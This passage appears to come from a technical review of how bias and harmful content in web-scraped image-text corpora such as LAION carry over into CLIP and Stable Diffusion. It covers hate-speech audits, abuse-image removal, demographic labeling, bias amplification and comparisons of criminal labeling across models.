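At a threshold of 0.5, the rate was 0.298% for LAION-400M and 0.344% for LAION-2B-en. At lower thresholds, the rates for hateful speech reached about 0.6% and 0.7%. The paper gives the 0.5 figures both for hateful speech alone and for the combined version, so it is not entirely clear which they describe. The "nearly 12%" rise in its abstract is deliberately cautious because it compares the top of one confidence interval with the bottom of the other. The central estimates differ by about 15%, which means LAION-2B-en had roughly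 one more flagged caption in every 2,200 than LAION-400M.

Sampling error cannot explain the difference, since the 95% intervals are 0.292–0.304% and 0.341–0.347%. A few unusually bad files did not cause it either, because the rates for individual files cluster around the average for each corpus. The intervals are probably somewhat too narrow, because nearly 30% of the pairs in LAION-2B-en are duplicates, and copies of one caption are not independent observations. But the intervals would not overlap even if they were considerably wider.

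### How far to trust the classifier

The intervals also don't account for the classifier's mistakes, which are a more serious problem. Birhane and colleagues print a few captions with their scores. A political headline claiming that Biden's spending will go to illegal immigrants scored 0.902 for hate, and readers will disagree about whether it belongs in the count. A joke begging anyone who knows a certain man to tell him to burn his trousers scored 0.517 for aggression, enough to count in the combined rate. A caption for a personalized T-shirt scored 0.559 for targeted speech. But captions describing sexual violence against women scored above 0.9, so the classifier does detect the kind of material it is meant to find.

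False alarms matter so much here because hateful captions are rare. Let *q* be the share of captions that the classifier flags, *r* the share of hateful captions it catches and *f* the share of harmless captions it flags by mistake. The true share of hateful captions, π, is then

$$\pi=\frac{q-f}{r-f}$$

If the classifier catches 80% of hateful captions and flags 0.344% of all captions, the true share of hateful captions depends heavily on how often it wrongly flags harmless ones. The true share is about 0.31% if it wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless captions, but about a fifth of that, 0.06%, if it wrongly flags 0.3%.

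The same problem affects the comparison between the two corpora. Suppose 0.2% of captions in both were hateful and the classifier caught 80% of them. A rise in false alarms from 0.14% to 0.18% would then reproduce the whole reported gap. That could happen if political headlines or joke T-shirts made up a larger share of the larger corpus. Birhane and colleagues acknowledge that nobody had tested pysentimiento on different varieties of English, and they call for repeating the audit with other classifiers.

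An investigator can read a few hundred randomly chosen flagged captions from each corpus and multiply the share that is really hateful by the share of all captions that were flagged. The result estimates how much of the corpus is hateful text that the classifier found. Hateful captions it missed are harder to count, because a random sample of unflagged captions contains very few of them.

### Why the rate went up

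If the rise is real, size alone does not explain it, because a larger random sample from the same source would have the same rate. Something about the selection must have changed. Birhane and colleagues suggest that LAION's program may have taken more from low-quality parts of Common Crawl. The other possible cause is the looser similarity cutoff, 0.28 instead of 0.30.

Suppose a fifth of the pairs in LAION-2B-en score between 0.28 and 0.30, and the rest have the same hate rate as LAION-400M. For the lower cutoff to explain the overall rate of 0.344%, the newly admitted pairs would need a rate of about 0.53%, nearly twice that of the others. This is possible, since loosely matched captions may include more slogans and insults, but not obvious.

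The table records each pair's similarity, so anyone can recompute the Hate Content Rate for LAION-2B-en using only pairs that score at least 0.30. If the rate falls to about 0.30%, the looser cutoff explains the rise, but if it stays near 0.34%, something else does. Until someone runs this test, the audit is good evidence that the two corpora differ but weak evidence that scraping more data makes a corpus more hateful.

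### Captions that image filters miss

LAION supplied a score from 0 to 1 for how unsafe each image was and recommended removing images above 0.5. The classifier that produces the score uses only the image, encoded as a CLIP vector. LAION reports that the classifier was right on 96.1% of 3,000 hand-labeled test images. Birhane and colleagues checked whether removing unsafe images would also remove hateful captions.

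Filtering by image score removes some of the hateful captions. In LAION-2B-en, about 6.3% of captions were hateful when the image scored 0.5 or more, against 0.24% when it scored less. The correlation between the image score and the hate score was only 0.227, and for aggressive speech it was 0.076. The paper describes what survives the filter as trace amounts, which understates the amount, because the great majority of images pass and even a low rate among them adds up. If the overall rate is 0.344%, roughly two-thirds of the hateful captions accompany images that pass the filter.

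The pairs that an image filter keeps may matter more for harmful associations than the ones it removes. Birhane and colleagues found inoffensive pictures with captions about sexual violence against women. An explicit picture with an explicit caption mostly trains a model to recognize explicit pictures, but an ordinary photograph of a woman with a violent sexual caption directly trains CLIP to associate pictures of ordinary women with that language. A classifier that checks only the picture can't detect this, so Birhane and colleagues recommend filtering images and text together.

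### Illegal images in LAION-5B

Sampling works for hateful text because there are millions of examples, but it fails for very rare material, which requires a search of the whole corpus. *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (Thiel, December 2023) reports such a search of LAION-5B for images of child sexual abuse. The study found 3,226 suspected images, of which outside experts validated 1,008, according to 404 Media. That is about one validated image in 5.8 million pairs. A random sample of 12.8 million pairs, the size of the hate audit, would contain about two on average.

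The Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* describes how researchers searched for abuse material without looking at the images. They mainly compared image fingerprints with databases of known abuse material, reported the matches to child-protection organizations, and had the Canadian Centre for Child Protection confirm them where possible. This method produces very few false alarms but finds only material that somebody has already reported.

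LAION withdrew LAION-5B and LAION-400M, then checked LAION-5B against about 16 million fingerprints from British and Canadian child-protection organizations and others from Stanford. It removed 2,236 matching links and released the cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, with 5.5 billion pairs in August 2024 (LAION, 2024). LAION calls the number of removed links an upper bound because many of them were probably dead. That bound covers only material the partner organizations knew about in July 2024, since abuse images missing from their lists would not have matched.

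LAION also found that its own classifier had rated the great majority of matching images as almost certainly unsafe, with scores above 0.99. A developer who followed the recommended cutoff of 0.5 would have excluded nearly all of them.

The finding also affected models. Thiel called for the withdrawal of "tainted models" that could still produce abuse imagery, as ABC News reported in *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*. Runway ML took down an older version of Stable Diffusion that the Stanford researchers had named as the most popular model for generating explicit images.

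Since the cleanup, the available corpus is no longer the one that trained the older models. LAION published two versions, both open only to researchers who state their affiliation. The "research" version leaves out about 65 million pairs that had an unsafe score above 0.95 and suspicious words in the caption. The "research-safe" version leaves out about 176 million, including most sexual images. Someone tracing sexualized depictions of women in Stable Diffusion's output would want to examine those pairs, so the "research" version is the better choice for that question. Both versions are also missing other pairs, because these removals don't account for the full difference from the original 5.85 billion.

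Even with the stricter, safe version of Re-LAION, the number of images counted as unsafe depends on which classifiers an investigator uses and how they combine the results. *MONET* kept only the LAION-2B-en images that also appear in that version, which removed 1.29 million images. It then ran three more classifiers on a merged pool that included images from other sources, and dropped any image that at least one classifier flagged. This removed another 1.19 million. Some of these were certainly false alarms, because removing images on a single flag catches more unsafe images but also discards more safe ones.

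### Personal data in CommonPool

Hong and colleagues dealt with much of the false-alarm problem by having people check automatic detections of personal information. An automatic tool flagged names in 1.3 million of their 12.8 million captions, but many of its detections were wrong, so they counted only those that people had confirmed.

Checking the keyword matches lowered their estimate of the number of résumés by a factor of more than 20. The keyword search found 3,770 candidates, of which 3,634 would still download, and 805 remained after the team removed fake and illegible documents. For 168 of these, they found a public profile or news article that matched the résumé on at least three details, such as a job title and a graduation year. The sample was a thousandth of CommonPool, so they estimate that the full corpus has between 136,000 and 200,000 such résumés. This is a lower bound, because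 the keywords miss some documents and not everyone has a public profile.

The audit's findings about faces are more relevant to harmful associations. By default, CommonPool's download program blurs the faces that a face detector finds. The team ran a second detector on 100,000 random images. In 1,445 of them, only the second detector found a face. People checked these images and confirmed human faces in 854. The rest were drawings or mistakes. Scaled up, this means the blurring misses every face in at least 100 million images.

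The DataComp team had reported that models trained on blurred images could still identify race and gender far better than chance, and suggested that either the detector missed some faces or the models used information outside the face. In the audit, the first detector reported faces in about a quarter of all images, so the images it missed entirely make up only about 3% of those with faces, and most of the missed faces are tiny. The models therefore probably relied heavily on hair, clothing and setting. Still, the missed images number 100 million, a quarter of the size of the original CLIP's training set, and nobody has trained a model without them to measure their effect.

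The missed faces were also in slightly darker images on average, a statistically significant difference. Brightness is a poor proxy for skin tone because it also depends on lighting. But if the detector does miss darker-skinned people more often, a larger share of their faces would stay unblurred in the training data, which would change the balance between groups.

### From presence to influence

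Hong and colleagues note that personal data in a corpus does not guarantee that a model will reveal it. The same caution applies to hateful captions, and the percentages can overstate or understate their effect on a model. A rate of 0.344% means that a model trained on LAION-2B-en in batches of 32,768 pairs, the size used for the original CLIP, would process about 113 flagged captions at every step. One of the 1,008 validated abuse images would appear only about once in 177 batches if they were spread evenly through the data.

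Frequent exposure does not show that the model learned a particular association. The flagged captions insult many different groups, and some don't insult anyone in the picture, so their effects may be scattered or partly cancel out. The model may also have learned the same association from accurate crime reports, which no hate classifier would flag.

Birhane and colleagues also tested models trained on the two LAION corpora, and those trained on the larger one labeled Black faces as criminal more often. This comparison cannot show whether the rise in hateful text was the cause, because the corpora also differ in size, similarity cutoff and everything else that LAION's program let in.

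The Hate Content Rate also does not measure who is in the pictures. If every flagged caption moved from photographs of one group to photographs of another, the rate would stay the same, but a model could learn different associations. Researchers need labels for the people in the images to count how often each group's photographs appear with crime-related words. Girrbach and colleagues produced such labels for LAION-400M.

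## Counting which people appear with which words

Girrbach and colleagues started with the 375.7 million image-text pairs from LAION-400M that they had downloaded in September 2022, about 91% of the original dataset. There were too many images to label by hand, so they chained together several automatic tools and had people check samples of the results.

### Labeling two hundred million people

The object detector YOLO11 drew a box around every person it found. The team set its confidence threshold low because a later step could discard false boxes but not recover people the detector had missed. This produced more than 276 million boxes. A human annotator checked 200 images and judged 82.5% correct. Another 10% had a box around something that was not a person, and 7.5% were missing at least one person. The team then dropped every box with a side shorter than 30 pixels, because automatic gender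 labels stopped matching human ones below that size. About 200 million boxes remained, in 107.5 million images.

For gender, the team used three image-reading assistants to label three million boxes as female, male, mixed or unclear. It kept 100,000 boxes, split evenly among the four categories. It kept a box only if all three assistants gave it the same label, but used a looser rule for the rare "mixed" category. The team then trained a much faster classifier, built on a SigLIP encoder, on these boxes and used it to label the whole corpus.

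Race and ethnicity needed an extra step. For each of seven categories, the team searched the captions for country names and ethnic terms, and took a million boxes from the matching images. It kept a box for training only if all three assistants chose the category the caption suggested. Of the candidates for "Black", 33.5% passed, compared with only 2.7% of those for "Latino". The Latino training set used 25,000 of the 26,809 boxes that passed, and it probably represents a narrow stereotype of what Latin Americans look like.

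On boxes held back from training, the classifiers were right about 97% of the time for gender and 87% for race. Those boxes had passed the same agreement test, so the difficult cases were missing. A better check used 648 images that two people labeled independently. The gender classifier never confused men with women, though it sometimes assigned a gender based on clothing when the annotators chose "unclear". For race, the team reports Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Kappa was 0.638 between the classifier and a person, and 0.654 between the two people. The classifier agrees with a person almost as well as another person does, but people often disagree, especially about who looks White, Latino or Middle Eastern.

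The labels record only how someone looks. They allow just two genders, and the race categories mix skin color with geography and ethnicity. These limits would be a serious flaw in a claim about any individual. The team releases the gender and race labels only on request. The limits matter less for tracing, because the picture is also CLIP's only source of information about the person.

Labeling errors are a bigger problem for small groups. Suppose 60 of every 100 labeled people are White and 2 are Middle Eastern. If the classifier mislabels just 2% of White people as Middle Eastern, that adds 1.2 people to the smaller group, and more than a third of the people with that label are actually White. Errors unrelated to the caption would make the groups look more alike than they are. But if the classifier uses uniforms or war-damaged streets as cues, it may label more people in conflict photographs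 as Middle Eastern, exaggerating that group's link with violence.

### Who appears with crime words

In the corpus, men appear in 42% of boxes and women in 35%. White people appear in about 28%, roughly four times the share of the next largest group, Black people. More than half of the boxes give no clear sign of race.

Girrbach and colleagues collected all images whose alt-text contained any of 63 crime-related words, such as "thief", "terrorist", "arrest" and "fraud". They left out images with unclear or mixed labels and compared each group's share of the rest with its usual share of the corpus:

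$$\Delta_g=\frac{P(g\mid\text{crime word})}{P(g)}-1$$

Here $P(g)$ is the usual share of group *g*, and $P(g\mid\text{crime word})$ is its share among images with a crime word in the caption. In these images, the share of men was 57% higher than usual, that of Black people 51% higher and that of Middle Eastern people 206% higher. The shares of Latino, Southeast Asian and South Asian people were 13% to 20% higher, while those of White and East Asian people were both 22% lower.

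These changes are relative, so the number of images they represent depends on the size of the group. The baseline shares in this table are assumed, and the last two columns give the numbers of people expected and found in 10,000 images with crime captions.

| Group | Assumed baseline share | Change | Expected | Found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 60% | −22% | 6,000 | 4,680 |
| Black | 14% | +51% | 1,400 | 2,114 |
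| Middle Eastern | 2% | +206% | 200 | 612 |

Most of the people in these images are White, so the racial skew appears only when the counts are compared with each group's size. By Bayes' rule, an image of group *g* is $1+\Delta_g$ times as likely to have a crime caption as an average image. An image of a Middle Eastern person is therefore about 3.9 times as likely to have one as an image of a White person (3.06 divided by 0.78). For Black people the ratio is about 1.9. These ratios do not depend on the assumed baselines.

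A person pictured with a crime word in the caption could be a police officer, a lawyer, a victim or an actor rather than a criminal, and a few of the words, such as "battery", also have harmless meanings. CLIP's training does not distinguish these cases, so even accurate captions about Black police officers could strengthen the link between Black people and crime.

The labels also make it possible to measure who appears with hateful captions, which the earlier audits could not do. Girrbach and colleagues ran pysentimiento, the hate-speech tool from those audits, on the full set of captions. Captions of women scored higher than captions of men for hateful, targeted and aggressive speech. This is partly because the tool's training focused on misogyny, and many of the high scores came from sexual content. An investigator would therefore find a bigger problem for women by checking only for hate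 speech, but a bigger problem for men by checking only for crime words.

A word list reveals only the associations that someone thought to look for. To search more widely, the team had an assistant describe each boxed person, then analyzed the descriptions with sparse autoencoders, networks that break a vector into recurring themes. The team ranked the themes for each group by pointwise mutual information, the logarithm of how many times more often a theme and a group occur together than chance would predict. Weapons and the military ranked high for Middle Eastern men, and assault ranked high for Black men. The top themes for White men included ice hockey and aging. Some results were puzzling, such as "volcanic eruption" for Black women. CLIP never trained on these descriptions, so the themes are better used to suggest words to count in the alt-text.

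### Testing whether the counts predict a model's bias

If co-occurrence shapes what models learn, models should link women to the words that mostly accompany women in the corpus. Girrbach and colleagues tested this with 2,261 social categories that each appear at least 100 times in the captions, such as "sailor", "client" and "homeowner". For each word, they took the matching images that showed only women or only men, and calculated the share that showed women.

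They then measured the gender skew of the same words in the models. For CLIP, they calculated how much closer each word's vector was to pictures of women than to pictures of men, using a standardized score like the one in an embedding association test. For Stable Diffusion 1.1 and 1.4, they generated images from prompts such as "A picture of a sailor" and calculated the share of people in them who were women. They aimed for 100 usable images per word and stopped after 500 attempts.

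A straight line fitted the results fairly well. For CLIP, R² was 0.71 with test pictures from LAION-400M, and 0.57 and 0.64 with two other sets of pictures. For the two Stable Diffusion models, it was 0.64 and 0.63. The model and the corpus counts were the same in all three CLIP tests, so the gap of 0.14 between the highest and lowest R² comes entirely from the choice of test pictures.

### What "60 to 70 percent" means

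The headline figure of 60–70% is the R² of that line:

$$R^2=1-\frac{\sum_c (y_c-\hat y_c)^2}{\sum_c (y_c-\bar y)^2}$$

For each word *c*, $y_c$ is the model's gender skew, $\hat y_c$ is the skew the line predicts from the corpus count, and $\bar y$ is the average skew over all words. An R² of 0.64 means that the line's squared errors add up to 36% of the total from guessing the average skew for every word.

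R² therefore measures how well the counts predict which words are more skewed than others, not how much skew there is. If every word moved the same distance toward men, the model would be more male-biased overall, but R² would not change. Nor would it change if every score doubled. Words that occur about equally with men and women in LAION-400M tend to be closer to men in CLIP, and R² does not reflect this overall shift.

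A linear fit on the co-occurrence counts predicts 60–70% of the bias, but this does not show that the counts caused that much of it, or that balancing them would remove that much. Girrbach and colleagues write in their conference abstract that co-occurrences "linearly explained" this part of the bias. The full paper's abstract uses "predicts", which is more accurate. English speakers also use "sailor" mostly for men in books, news and advertising, so a model could learn the same skew from another source. To show cause, researchers would need to retrain the model on data in which gender and role are no longer correlated.

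Counts from one corpus can predict bias in a model trained on another. They fit Stable Diffusion well, even though it was trained on parts of LAION-5B. Other web corpora may be just as similar. When Girrbach and colleagues ran their labeling tools on CC12M, a separate set of 12 million web-scraped image-text pairs, they found much the same mix of people.

The figure also applies only to gender. The team's results for race were inconclusive because too few images pair the test words with people who are not White. If 2% of the people in a word's images are Middle Eastern, 500 images contain about ten of them, and chance could easily make that seven or thirteen. The corpus counts show a strong racial skew in crime captions, but nobody has used this test to show that racial skews in the counts predict those in the models.

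Even for gender, the fit is much worse for crime words. Girrbach and colleagues repeated the comparison with 59 of them and found that nearly all leaned male in both the corpus and CLIP, but the correlation was low, which the team attributes to the small sample. The counts correctly predict that "burglar" and "arson" will both lean male, but they do not reliably predict which of the two CLIP will link more strongly to men.

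### What a straight line misses

Some of the remaining variation may come from indirect co-occurrence. Suppose "ringleader" rarely appears with a recognizable person but often appears in captions with "gangster", which appears with men. The text encoder could place the two words close together and so link "ringleader" to men, although a direct count would show almost no association. Girrbach and colleagues did not model such indirect links but consider them the most promising next step.

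Fitting a cubic curve instead of a straight line raised R² by only one to three points. For CLIP, the curve showed that the most male-dominated words were more skewed than the line predicted. For Stable Diffusion, the team suspects an S-shaped curve, in which a moderate skew in the data becomes an extreme one in the images. The cubic fit did not fully capture this shape, probably because many words that mostly accompany women in the data still produced mostly images of men.

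### The bias amplification paradox

An S-shaped curve would mean that the generator exaggerates the skew in its training data, which researchers call bias amplification. Such amplification is puzzling because training rewards a generator for matching its data. *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation* (Seshadri, Singh and Elazar, 2023) traces most of the apparent amplification to how researchers compare the generated images with the training data.

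They tested Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5 on 62 occupations, with four prompts for each and 500 images per prompt. They also sampled 500 training pairs whose captions named each occupation. If *G* is the percentage of women in the generated images and *T* the percentage in the training images, the amplification is

$$A=|G-50|-|T-50|$$

Women appeared in 25% of the training images of engineers and 10% of the generated ones. These shares are 25 and 40 percentage points from an even split, so the amplification was 15 points. The average for version 1.4 across all occupations and prompts was 12.57 points.

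But the test prompts differ from the training captions. Prompts such as "A photo of the face of an engineer" deliberately leave out gender, while 59.5% of the captions mention it. Captions are also more likely to mention gender when it is unexpected. For mechanics, 68% of the captions for images of women mentioned gender, compared with 30% for images of men.

Suppose 1,000 images of mechanics show 250 women and 750 men. Removing the images whose captions state gender leaves 80 women and 525 men, so only 13% of the rest show women. The remaining captions are the ones most like the prompt "a mechanic", so a generator that had learned its data perfectly would draw about 13% women for that prompt. A researcher who compared this with the overall 25% would wrongly conclude that the generator had amplified the bias.

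Captions and prompts can also differ in meaning. In the training data, "president" often meant the head of a company or a club, while the generator drew national leaders. Seshadri and colleagues therefore tried choosing the 500 captions whose wording was closest to each prompt. They also tried the reverse and used the training captions themselves as prompts. The results for version 1.4 were:

| Comparison | Average amplification (points) |
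|---|---|
| Any caption naming the occupation | 12.57 |
| Captions that do not state gender | 8.66 |
| Captions closest to the prompt | 6.76 |
| Closest captions that do not state gender | 4.35 |
| Training captions used as prompts | 0.68 |

The last figure makes the generator look more faithful than it is in ordinary use. When a caption says "female mechanic", the generator only has to follow the instruction, and it drew the stated gender 98% of the time. For captions that did not state gender, the amplification was 2.05 points. The 4.35-point figure is more relevant to everyday prompts, but amplification varied widely between them, averaging 1.11 points for "A photo of the face of" a worker and 8.72 for "A portrait photo of" one. Seshadri and colleagues could not tell how much of the remainder came from Stable Diffusion's CLIP text encoder, because OpenAI has not released the encoder's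 training data.

This finding suggests improving the transfer test by counting only captions that do not state gender. Girrbach and colleagues counted all captions containing a word, including those that state gender, but prompted Stable Diffusion with the word alone. The narrower count would match the prompts better and might explain part of the S-shape. It would not require new labels for the people in the images.

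Many studies instead measure "amplification" against the real workforce. In *A Large Scale Analysis of Gender Biases in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2025), generators almost always exaggerated the male majority in occupations where most US workers are men. *Newer Is Not Fairer* (2026) reports that, across 20 occupations, the share of women in Stable Diffusion 1.5's images was on average 27.1 percentage points lower than in US labor statistics, and 20.4 points lower for the newer Stable Diffusion 3 Medium. These gaps matter to users, but they combine bias in the training data with bias the generator adds, because web images may already show a smaller share of women than the workforce has. Someone tracing a bias to its data needs to compare the generator's output with the training corpus.

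### Sampling settings that change the bias

The skew of a generator also depends on how it is run. The most important setting is the guidance scale, which controls how closely the image follows the prompt. At each denoising step, the generator estimates the noise twice, once with the prompt and once with an empty prompt ($\varnothing$), and then exaggerates the difference:

$$\tilde\epsilon=\epsilon(\varnothing)+w\,[\epsilon(\text{prompt})-\epsilon(\varnothing)]$$

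At a scale *w* of 1, this is the estimate with the prompt. Higher values push the image further toward whatever distinguishes the prompt from an empty one. Stable Diffusion 1.5 uses a scale of 7.5 by default.

In an idealized model, guidance multiplies the probability of each image by how well the prompt fits it, raised to the power *w*, the guidance scale. Suppose "lawyer" fits images of men 1.2 times as well as images of women, and the empty prompt produces both equally often. The odds of drawing a man are then $1.2^w$ to 1, so 55% of the images show men at a scale of 1 and 80% at 7.5. Real generators do not follow this formula exactly, but it produces an S-shaped relationship between the share of men without guidance and the share with it. Guidance could therefore account for some of the curve that Girrbach and colleagues suspected.

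In *Stay Fair! Ensuring Group Fairness in Diffusion Models Across Guidance Scales*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of the guidance scale by changing only that setting. They tested FLUX.2, a recent open generator, at five scales from 1 to 5 on 33 occupations. On average, the gap between an occupation's highest and lowest share of women was 15.9 percentage points. They separate the total bias into model bias, which is present at a reference scale, and guidance bias, which appears when the scale changes. Only model bias can be compared directly with counts from the corpus.

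On FLUX.2, guidance strengthened the real-world majority in 96.2% of the tests for mostly male occupations, but in only 39.6% of those for mostly female ones. Kim and colleagues trace this difference to the empty prompt, which is skewed toward women. Guidance pushes images away from the empty prompt, so it can shift an occupation toward men even when the model already produces slightly more women than men for it. The direction of the shift changed at 63% women. When the team made the empty prompt's vector more male, that point moved to 50%, which is good evidence for their explanation. A similar effect in the older Stable Diffusion models might explain why words that mostly accompany women in LAION-400M often produced men, although the team did not test that.

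The number of denoising steps can also affect gender skew. In *How I Met Your Bias*, Roos, Iakovleva and colleagues (2026) prompted Stable Diffusion 2.1 for "A portrait photo of a lawyer" and varied only the number of steps. As the steps increased, the share of men rose from 94.9% to 98.7%, reducing the share of women from 5.1% to 1.3%. Image quality stopped improving well before the skew stopped growing.

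Roos and colleagues also trained small generators on handwritten digits, most of which had a background color specific to the digit. These generators took a digit class instead of a written prompt, so captions and prompts could not differ as they do for Stable Diffusion. The generators still showed less skew than the training data at low guidance scales and more at high ones. Amplification can therefore be real, even though differences between captions and prompts explain much of it in Stable Diffusion.

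The wording of the prompt can matter more than the guidance scale. *Efficient Fairness Auditing Across Guidance Scales in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Rahman, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) tested Stable Diffusion 1.5 on three prompts, using the same starting noise at every scale. Lawyers came out mostly male and librarians mostly female at every scale, while scientists scored close to parity. In *Newer Is Not Fairer*, by contrast, women made up at most 18% of the scientists drawn by any of the Stable Diffusion models. Rahman and colleagues asked for a lead scientist in a lab coat and goggles, and averaged CLIP's scores for how masculine each image looked. Goggles hide part of the face, so scores near the middle may partly reflect CLIP's uncertainty rather than equal numbers of men and women.

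An investigator comparing a generator with its corpus should use several prompts and match each to captions with similar wording. The first test should use a guidance scale of 1, which turns guidance off, because the generator's output is then closest to the distribution it learned from the data. Repeating the test at the default scale shows how much guidance adds to the skew that users see.

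## Comparing models trained on different corpora

Web corpora resemble one another, so a model's bias can match the counts in a corpus it wasn't trained on. A stricter test is whether the bias changes when the corpus does. Few investigators can afford to train new models for this test. In *Reproducible scaling laws for contrastive language-image learning*, Cherti, Beaumont and colleagues (2022) used up to 1,520 data-center processors at once to train their models. But anyone can compare models that others have already trained on different corpora. OpenCLIP, an open-source project, offers more than a hundred models for download. Such a comparison is a natural experiment, because the investigator did not choose how the corpora differ, and the models usually differ in other ways too.

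### What changes along with the corpus

Cherti and colleagues trained CLIP models of several sizes on LAION-400M and LAION-2B-en. The B/32 encoder is "base" size and cuts images into patches 32 pixels wide, while L/14 is "large", with nearly three times as many parameters and patches 14 pixels wide. Comparing two L/14 models, one trained on each corpus, removes differences in size and architecture but not in training. The LAION-400M model made 32 passes through its corpus, processing about 13 billion image-text pairs in total. The LAION-2B-en model processed about 32 billion pairs but made only 14 passes through its larger corpus.

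Training length alone can change the result of comparing two corpora. When the corpus grew from 400 million to 2 billion pairs, the accuracy of B/32 and B/16 models stayed the same or fell if they processed only 3 or 13 billion pairs in training, but clearly improved if they processed 34 billion. Batch size also varied, from about 32,000 to 88,000 pairs, though this changed accuracy by only 0.2–0.5%. These checks measured accuracy, so they are weak evidence about harmful labels.

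A larger corpus may also contain different material. To check this, Cherti and colleagues trained a B/32 model on a random 400 million pairs from LAION-2B-en and found no significant difference in performance between it and the model trained on LAION-400M. Testing these two models for bias would show whether models learn different associations from the two corpora when the number of pairs is the same.

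There is good evidence that the training corpus affects a model's behavior in general. OpenAI's CLIP models and the LAION models have the same architectures and nearly the same training recipe. But as training compute grows, OpenAI's models improve faster at classifying images, while the LAION models improve faster at finding the image that fits a caption. Cherti and colleagues attribute this difference to the corpora because their tests suggested that batch size did not explain it.

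### Face labels after training on LAION-400M and LAION-2B

In a 2023 preprint, Birhane and colleagues tested L/14 models for harmful labels. *The Dark Side of Dataset Scaling* (Birhane, Dehdashtian and colleagues, 2024) extended the test to 14 models. Both papers used 597 portraits from the Chicago Face Database, whose subjects reported their own race and gender. All the subjects wear the same grey T-shirt and have a neutral expression, against a plain white background. The models chose from eight labels: "human being" plus the four non-human and three crime labels from OpenAI's earlier test of CLIP.

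The table gives the percentage of faces labeled "criminal", first for LAION-400M and then for LAION-2B-en.

| Group | B/32 | B/16 | L/14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black men | 99.5 → 79.6 | 89.0 → 49.5 | 12.4 → 77.4 |
| Latino men | 98.1 → 51.0 | 84.1 → 38.5 | 1.9 → 71.2 |
| White men | 89.2 → 33.3 | 62.6 → 26.9 | 8.1 → 61.3 |
| Asian men | 88.9 → 9.6 | 41.8 → 9.6 | 0.0 → 28.8 |
| Black women | 81.5 → 8.2 | 43.8 → 32.7 | 21.2 → 41.3 |

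The paper's best-known result is the rise for L/14 of 65 percentage points for Black men and 69 for Latino men, which its abstract writes as percentages. The preprint puts the starting rate for Black men at 14.0% instead of 12.4%, probably because it used only the last saved version of the LAION-400M model. For the smaller encoders, moving to the larger corpus reduced the rate for every group in the table. LAION-2B-en has a higher Hate Content Rate than LAION-400M, but this cannot explain the L/14 result by itself, because the smaller encoders trained on the same two corpora.

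Much of the L/14 rise was also a switch from one crime label to another. Among Black men, the share labeled "criminal" rose by 63 points on the last saved version, while the share labeled "suspicious person" fell by 65. Among White men, the first share rose by 54 points and the second fell by 52. The share of all faces labeled "human being" fell from 18.6% to 9.4%. That fall came from women, with drops of 56 points for White women, 41 for Latina women and 15 for Black women. Among Asian men, the share rose by 50 points. When the three crime labels are combined, there is almost no change for Black men, and the largest increase is for White women.

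Small changes in the vectors can cause switches this large. The test multiplies each cosine similarity by 100 and converts the results to probabilities as CLIP's training loss does. If the similarity to "criminal" rises by 0.02 while that to "suspicious person" stays the same, the odds of "criminal" over "suspicious person" grow by a factor of $e^2$, or about 7.4. A face that was slightly closer to one label can easily end up with the other.

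The portraits may also make models more likely to choose crime labels. A neutral face looking straight at the camera against a blank wall resembles a police mugshot, and captions of mugshots often mention crime. This could raise the rate of crime labels for every group, though it would not explain the differences between groups. In preliminary work, the 2024 team also found that the "criminal" label correlated strongly with facial measurements such as width-to-height ratio.

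The L/14 comparison has only one training run per corpus, so nobody knows how much the rate would vary if the same recipe were run again with a different random seed. Birhane and colleagues accept that batch size and the number of passes through the data probably influenced the results, and that a different choice of labels could reverse them. They still attribute the harm directly to dataset scaling, which this comparison can't establish. The results do show that accuracy is a poor guide to harmful labeling. OpenAI's L/14 model and the LAION-2B-en model have almost the same ImageNet accuracy (75.3% and 75.4%), but OpenAI's model labeled 20.4% of Black men "criminal" and the LAION-2B-en model labeled 77.4%.

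### Encoder size and corpus source

Al Sahili, Patras and Purver (2025), in *Data Matters Most*, compared six models to separate the effects of encoder size, corpus size and corpus source. Each model had a B/32 or L/14 encoder and was trained on OpenAI's 400 million pairs, LAION-400M or LAION-2B-en. They tested the models on about 11,000 FairFace portraits and on PATA, a set of 4,934 photographs of people in scenes such as offices and laboratories.

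Their main measure, Max Skew, is the relative gap between two groups. If a model gives a crime label to 12% of one group and 8% of another, the skew is (12 − 8)/8, or 0.5. For race, they average the skew over all pairs of groups. The last column of this table shows the FairFace results converted to percentage points, assuming equal numbers of men and women.

| Corpus | Encoder | Faces given a crime label | Gender skew | Racial skew | Approximate gender gap (points) |
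|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | B/32 | 8% | 1.19 | 1.81 | 6 |
| OpenAI | L/14 | 13% | 0.23 | 5.28 | 3 |
| LAION-400M | B/32 | 6% | 0.45 | 1.64 | 2 |
| LAION-400M | L/14 | 3% | 2.18 | 2.76 | 3 |
| LAION-2B-en | B/32 | 5% | 1.07 | 1.30 | 3 |
| LAION-2B-en | L/14 | 3% | 2.65 | 4.02 | 3 |

The larger encoder had much less gender skew than the smaller one when trained on OpenAI's corpus, but much more when trained on either LAION corpus. Al Sahili and colleagues conclude that the effect of size depends on the data, and treat the corpus source as the main driver of bias.

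The contrast is weaker in percentage points. The larger LAION encoders gave fewer crime labels, and when only 3% of faces get the label, a gap of three points is a large relative difference. In percentage points, the gender gap hardly changed with encoder size for the LAION models, while it halved for OpenAI's. The contrast is also weaker on PATA, where the larger LAION-2B-en encoder had less gender skew than the smaller one (1.24 against 1.98).

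The results for race do not fit the opposite-effects account. The larger encoder had more racial skew in five of the six comparisons across the two photo sets, including OpenAI's models on FairFace. But the paper's text describes racial skew in OpenAI's models as roughly flat. The abstract also says that LAION data improve gender fairness and increase racial skew, while the main table mostly shows the reverse at 400 million pairs. The table is safer to rely on because the abstract and text summarize it.

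Moving from LAION-400M to LAION-2B-en increased the crime skew in six of eight comparisons, counting gender and race separately. This is some evidence that the larger corpus makes crime labels more uneven. But on FairFace, both L/14 models gave a crime label to 3% of faces, so the jump seen in the Chicago test did not appear. The Chicago test used more uniform portraits and offered "human being" as the only harmless label, so the jump probably depends heavily on the test.

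### A regression on 131 models

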